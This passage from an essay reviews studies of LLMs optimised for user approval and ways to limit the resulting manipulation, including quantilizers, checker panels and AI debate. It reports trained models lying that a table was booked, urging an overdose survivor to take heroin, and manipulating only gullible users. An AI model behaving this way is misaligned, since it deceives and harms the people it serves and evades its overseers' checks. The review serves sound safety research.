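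*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated training on feedback from simulated users. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and placed it in four settings, in which users had personal problems, wanted to book something, were unsure whether to do something risky, or had political questions. In each round, other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, and repeated the process with the updated model.

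At the start, the model almost always behaved well, except in some cases in the setting about risky actions. Within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour, which then became more extreme. It told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. When a restaurant's booking system failed, the model told the user the table was reserved. In early experiments, training on only the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

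The model also learned whom to manipulate. In one version of the personal-problems setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, and the prompt included notes on each user's character. After training, the model behaved well with most users and harmfully with the 2%. The researchers showed this with two almost identical prompts from a man who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him his staff and family were weak and he should assert his dominance.

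The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly successful. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model veto harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the original and the manipulative models.

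All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. Users in the personal-problems setting, for example, approved of replies that supported their desire to drink, steal or take drugs. The experiment is good evidence that training will find and exploit such approval where it exists, but it doesn't measure how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough, which the 2% result supports.

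### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a design closer to best-of-N. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. For each of 1,024 sources per task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model once on the versions most readers preferred and tested it on 1,024 new sources.

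GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of problem. The first two numeric columns show the share of messages flagged before and after training on the winners. The last column shows the relative change, averaged across both models and two training methods, when El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Change with the second audience |
|---|---|---|---|
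| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.4% | +18% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% → 30.0% | 23.0% → 24.5% | +19% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 0% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.0% → 1.2% | −6% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.0% | 7.8% → 6.6% | +9% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. It comes from Qwen under the other training method, which also taught the model to predict the readers' comments. Most of the other changes are small in absolute terms, and disinformation from Llama on social media fell. The checks were also fairly crude, because they counted a message as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source, even a harmless one.

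Even so, one result illustrates the difference between filtering and training. A filter that chose between two of the original Qwen model's posts could have raised disinformation from 1.7% to at most about 3.3%. Training on the winners of such choices raised it to 4.0%, and the other method raised it further. The 4.0% is an average of three rounds of checking, one of which gave 3.2%, so training on the winners may not really have exceeded the filter's limit. Some of the change might also come from fine-tuning itself, regardless of which messages the model learned from.

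Each simulated reader in the first audience was a language model playing a character from a short biography, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Readers in the second audience had only an age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Populism and misrepresentation increased with both audiences, which makes those findings more credible than the other three.

El and Zou checked one result with people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), participants said that the trained Llama model's product description would make them more likely to buy than the original model's. Only 38 people gave those answers, so they are weaker evidence than 925 independent judgements, but they suggest that training for simulated approval can win some real approval. The researchers did not test whether the misleading descriptions were the ones people preferred.

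### Training to persuade people

Experiments that measured changes of mind in real people have found less benefit from training on winners. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) showed 835 people texts on ten political issues and measured their views before and after. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it on conspiracy websites, which made it willing to write persuasively. Training it next to imitate a collection of persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. The final stage, training on pairs of arguments for the same claim and favouring the one that had changed people's minds more, added only 0.03 standard deviations.

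The last step resembles training on the winners, and it made almost no difference. Hackenburg and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Llama models on their most persuasive conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the cycle of generating, selecting and training, but neither of these experiments did. Dalmiere and colleagues also took their pairs from an existing dataset rather than from the model they were training. It may also be harder to change someone's political views than to get a thumbs-up from them.

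Studies with simulated readers show larger effects here too. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to persuade another language model. The trained model became about as persuasive as far larger ones, and its advantage carried over to other simulated readers. The 45 people in the study only judged whether the simulated reader's changes of opinion were reasonable.

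### What freezing the weights prevents

Freezing the weights stops one person's approval from changing what the model writes for everyone else, and it keeps safety tests useful for longer. Engineers can still rely on a measured base rate next month if the prompts and settings are the same. A model in training needs a new test after each round, and the usual tests may miss what it has learned.

Targeting doesn't necessarily require training, however. A selector that predicted each user's approval separately could pick harmful replies for gullible users and honest ones for the rest, with the same frozen model writing all the candidates. The original Llama model rarely wrote harmful replies, which would have protected its users because this selector would have had few to pick.

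Feedback through the prompt can also undo much of the protection, because it can change the base distribution a lot without changing the weights. But it is easier to inspect and reverse than training. Someone can read the prompt, notice that all the example plans open with a compliment, and delete them.

How long the model stays frozen also matters. A developer might freeze each release for three months, record which replies users approve of, and train the next release on them. Williams and colleagues point out that some companies already retrain their chatbots on user feedback. The N-fold limit would still apply to each release, but if users had rewarded flattery, the next release would start with a higher base rate of flattery.

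## Selection rules that limit the amplification

Under best-of-N, the official picks her favorite draft, so each extra draft is another chance for the model to produce the kind of text she likes most. If she instead read the drafts one at a time and signed the first one she found acceptable, the amount of manipulation that reaches her would depend on how strict she is, not on how many drafts the model can supply.

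### Taking the first acceptable draft

Suppose one draft in a thousand is manipulative, and the official approves 90% of manipulative drafts and 10% of the others. Her overall approval rate is

A = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.1008,

or about one draft in ten. Because the drafts are independent, the first one she approves is a random pick from all the drafts she would approve, however many she has already rejected. About 0.9% of those (0.0009/0.1008) are manipulative. A million drafts in reserve wouldn't change that figure, whereas best-of-1,000 can deliver manipulation 63% of the time if the selector always ranks it top.

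More generally, if she approves a share a of the manipulative drafts,

probability of delivering a manipulative draft = p × a/A ≤ p/A,

because a can't exceed 1. The amplification factor is therefore at most 1/A, which is about 9.9 here.

The average number of drafts she reads is also 1/A, so the rule is hardly safer than best-of-N for the same amount of reading. Best-of-10 has a ceiling of 1.0%. The rule's advantage is that she stops after about ten drafts even when she could easily generate a thousand, which follows Armstrong's advice to search less.

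A very strict official loses this protection. If she approved only one honest draft in a thousand but 90% of the manipulative ones, 47% of the plans she signed would be manipulative. The same can happen to a less strict official on a hard problem, where few honest drafts look acceptable. She can limit the damage by giving up after, say, sixteen drafts and signing nothing. The N-fold limit then applies as well as the cap of 1/A.

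The cap is also easy to estimate. She can find A by counting the drafts she rejects, without knowing what manipulation looks like, though she would need a separate count for each kind of prompt.

### Quantilizers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *New paper* (2015) introduced a rule with a similar cap, proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks the possible outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, which is the top tenth when q = 0.1.

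A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* describes how to build a quantilizer from a language model. The developer scores many drafts to find the score that only a fraction q of them exceed, then draws new drafts until one exceeds it. This is the first-acceptable rule with the threshold set so that A equals q.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states Taylor's results formally. If D(y) is the probability of an output under the base distribution and Q(y) its probability under the quantilizer, then

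Q(y) ≤ D(y)/q.

A quantilizer gives outputs below the top fraction q a probability of zero and divides the probabilities of the rest by q so that they again add up to 1. The expected value of any hidden cost that is never negative can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1/q, even if nobody knows what causes the cost. If one draft in a thousand contains a trick that would cost the city £1 million, an unfiltered draft has an expected hidden cost of £1,000, and a 0.1-quantilizer can raise that to at most £10,000.

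Best-of-10 gives the same guarantee because of the N-fold limit. But Taylor also proved that, when only the average hidden cost under the base distribution is known, no rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher average score than a quantilizer. The table shows the difference for normally distributed scores, in standard deviations above a typical draft.

| Cap on amplification | Quantilizer's average score | Best-of-N's average score |
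|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.76 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.67 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.37 | 3.24 |

A 0.1-quantilizer scores about as well as best-of-16 and has a lower cap on amplification, but it scores about 1.5 standard deviations below best-of-1,000. If the score has a correlation of only 0.3 with real quality, switching from best-of-1,000 to the quantilizer lowers expected quality by about 0.45 standard deviations. The loss could be smaller if high scores stop tracking quality at large N.

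One reader of the forum post suggested skipping the highest-scoring outputs, for example by sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles. This would still amplify any output at most tenfold, but it would exclude a trick that outranked every honest draft. The average score would fall from 1.76 to about 1.30. Another commenter doubted that this would help much, because in most cases where the top outputs are bad, some slightly lower ones would be bad too. That seems right for flattery, which can raise a mediocre plan's score without putting it at the very top.

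A quantilizer also inherits the faults of its base distribution. Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulative cues at a rate of 8.8%, so a tenfold cap would allow a rate of up to 88%, which is almost no protection. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the rule picks each of seven replies from the top tenth, the caps multiply, and a whole conversation can become up to ten million times as likely as under the base model.

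Carey points out that Taylor's guarantee holds only if the score can't understate an output's true value by an unlimited amount. He tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one, the aim was to make a simulated robot hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the score-maximising agent on all three tasks, but only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task was clearly better than imitating all the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied.

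### Penalising unusual drafts

Regularised best-of-N still picks the highest-scoring draft, but it first subtracts a penalty from each score, so the winner must be both appealing and fairly normal. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) compares several penalties. One is larger for drafts the model was less likely to write, another for drafts that differ more from the other candidates, and a third for shorter answers. A setting called β controls the size of the penalty.

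Other tested versions draw the winner at random. In the ideal form of one, an output's probability is proportional to π(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where π(y) is its base probability and r(y) its score. If scores run from 0 to 1, no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely, so a β of 0.43 gives a cap of about ten. This form also maximises the average true reward under the most damaging score errors within a certain range.

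A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 128 answers to each prompt. Five preference models were each tested as the selector, and a sixth was the standard of quality. The penalty for differing from the other candidates beat plain best-of-N in 49.0% to 62.2% of comparisons, depending on the selector, and the length penalty did so in 49.9% to 54.8%, where 50% would be a tie. The 62.2% result came with a selector whose rankings had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard. With that selector, even a random answer beat best-of-N 52.7% of the time.

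The random version with the worst-case guarantee had a win rate of at most 42.3%, and in ten of fifteen settings it did worse than a random answer. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the selectors' real errors may have exceeded the range the guarantee covers. They also found that the model gives shorter answers higher probability, so a penalty based on probability partly rewards short answers.

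None of these tests measured manipulation or had people judge the answers. A penalty for unusual text should help against bizarre drafts that only a preference model would score highly. It would do little against a compliment that appears in a fifth of the drafts, because such drafts are not unusual.

### Panels of checkers

Another approach keeps the first-acceptable rule and replaces the single approver with a panel. In Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), a model writes one draft and n checkers, also language models, vote on it independently. If at least k approve, the system delivers the draft, and otherwise the model writes a new one. With b as the share of bad drafts, and P_b and P_g as the chances that a bad and a good draft pass the vote, the failure rate among delivered drafts is

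b × P_b/(b × P_b + (1 − b) × P_g).

The paper tests this on one mathematics problem and one attempt to extract a password. When a user insisted on a wrong answer to the mathematics problem, GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly 62% of the time. With six checkers, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, at about 6.6 times the cost of a single answer. An older model revealed the password in 22% of its replies, but in only 3.2% of those that passed the checkers. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, though its predicted failure rates match a threshold of three. With four, the formula predicts a failure rate of about 4% for the mathematics problem.

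The checkers for the mathematics problem saw only the question and the final answer, so the user's insistence couldn't sway them. The city could similarly give checkers a plan's cost estimates without its prose.

Watts and Sokol also calculate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 40 to 160 times as much as a single draft, depending on the task and the method of estimation. The calculation assumes that the output with the highest approval rate is safe, which they admit cannot be fully guaranteed. The votes may be independent, but checkers built from the same model will tend to share weaknesses. For example, a trick might appear in one draft per thousand and win each checker's approval 95% of the time, while an honest draft wins it 80% of the time. With one checker, about 0.12% of delivered drafts would contain the trick. Requiring unanimous approval would raise this to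 3% with twenty checkers and 84% with fifty. Adding checkers makes the selection stricter without correcting its bias, and with fifty the system would have to draw about 11,000 drafts for each one it delivers.

Letting the checkers discuss the draft may not help either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that debate among AI judges can make their verdicts less robust, because a judge with a stronger rhetorical style can win the others over with a fallacious argument, or an early argument can anchor the discussion. Those judges are trying to agree on a verdict, so the result might be different if someone were assigned to argue against the draft.

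### Filtering both sides of a debate

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) filtered a frozen model's arguments for persuasiveness, with and without an opponent. Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't read. In the debate condition, two copies of a model that had the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the consultancy condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions. A preference model chose each argument from up to 32 candidates, based on its predicted persuasiveness to the judge.

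| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These accuracies are for GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, with best-of-16. The language-model judges were more accurate when stronger filtering made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when it made a single adviser more persuasive. With one adviser, filtering improved arguments for incorrect answers more. Khan and colleagues suggest that this was because the model already argued well for correct answers, so selection had more room to improve its arguments for incorrect ones, possibly by finding deceptive approaches. In a debate, filtering gave a larger advantage to the debater with the correct answer, who could also expose the opponent's false claims. Persuasive skill stopped rising beyond 16 candidates, although the test with 32 also used a higher temperature.

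Adding judges had a similarly mixed effect. Taking a majority vote among several verdicts from the same model raised accuracy by four percentage points after a debate but lowered it by up to half a point after consultancy. If a misleading case convinces most of the judges, adding more votes does not correct the error.

The debaters could also quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Without this tool, accuracy fell in both conditions because it was easier to lie for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues therefore expect debate to need verifiable evidence. For a bridge plan, traffic counts and contractors' bids might serve as such evidence, but there is none yet for what will happen after the bridge is built.

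### When debate has helped since

Later experiments mostly tested whether debate helps a judge, without varying how strongly a filter selected for persuasiveness. They still give some idea of when a persuasive opponent is useful.

The opponent has to know something that the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's performance over hearing only the proposer in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. This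 explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so the official may not need a full debate to get a useful objection to a plan.

Debate's advantage seems more reliable with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. The correlation between their final judgements and the truth was 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after one adviser. People's accuracy barely changed when the single adviser shared their initial belief.

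*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had people and language models judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so people did little better than that even after the debate. Among the language models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. A developer who replaced the human official with an AI judge might therefore lose the benefit of debate.

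When identical AI judges discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that wrong positions can be more persuasive when both sides are otherwise equal. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, whose members may be less likely to share a blind spot.

Arguments for the truth also don't always look better. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their prior beliefs, but their arguments for the opposite positions received higher ratings for quality, especially clarity and relevance. A filter that rewards clear writing could therefore strengthen the side that contradicts the model's prior beliefs.

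In Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked together to find where they disagreed and examine the evidence. Non-expert AI judges then reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. This suggests that some of the effort debaters put into winning is wasted or harmful, even when each has an opponent.

Filtering for persuasiveness has helped people and models find the truth when an equally filtered opponent knew the facts and the judge could check the evidence. The official could have one model argue for a bridge plan and another argue against it, with both quoting the same surveys. She could also act only on confident verdicts. When Khan and colleagues set aside human judgements made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. The residents who receive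 her toll leaflet hear from only one side, like the judges with a single adviser, who became less accurate as filtering increased.
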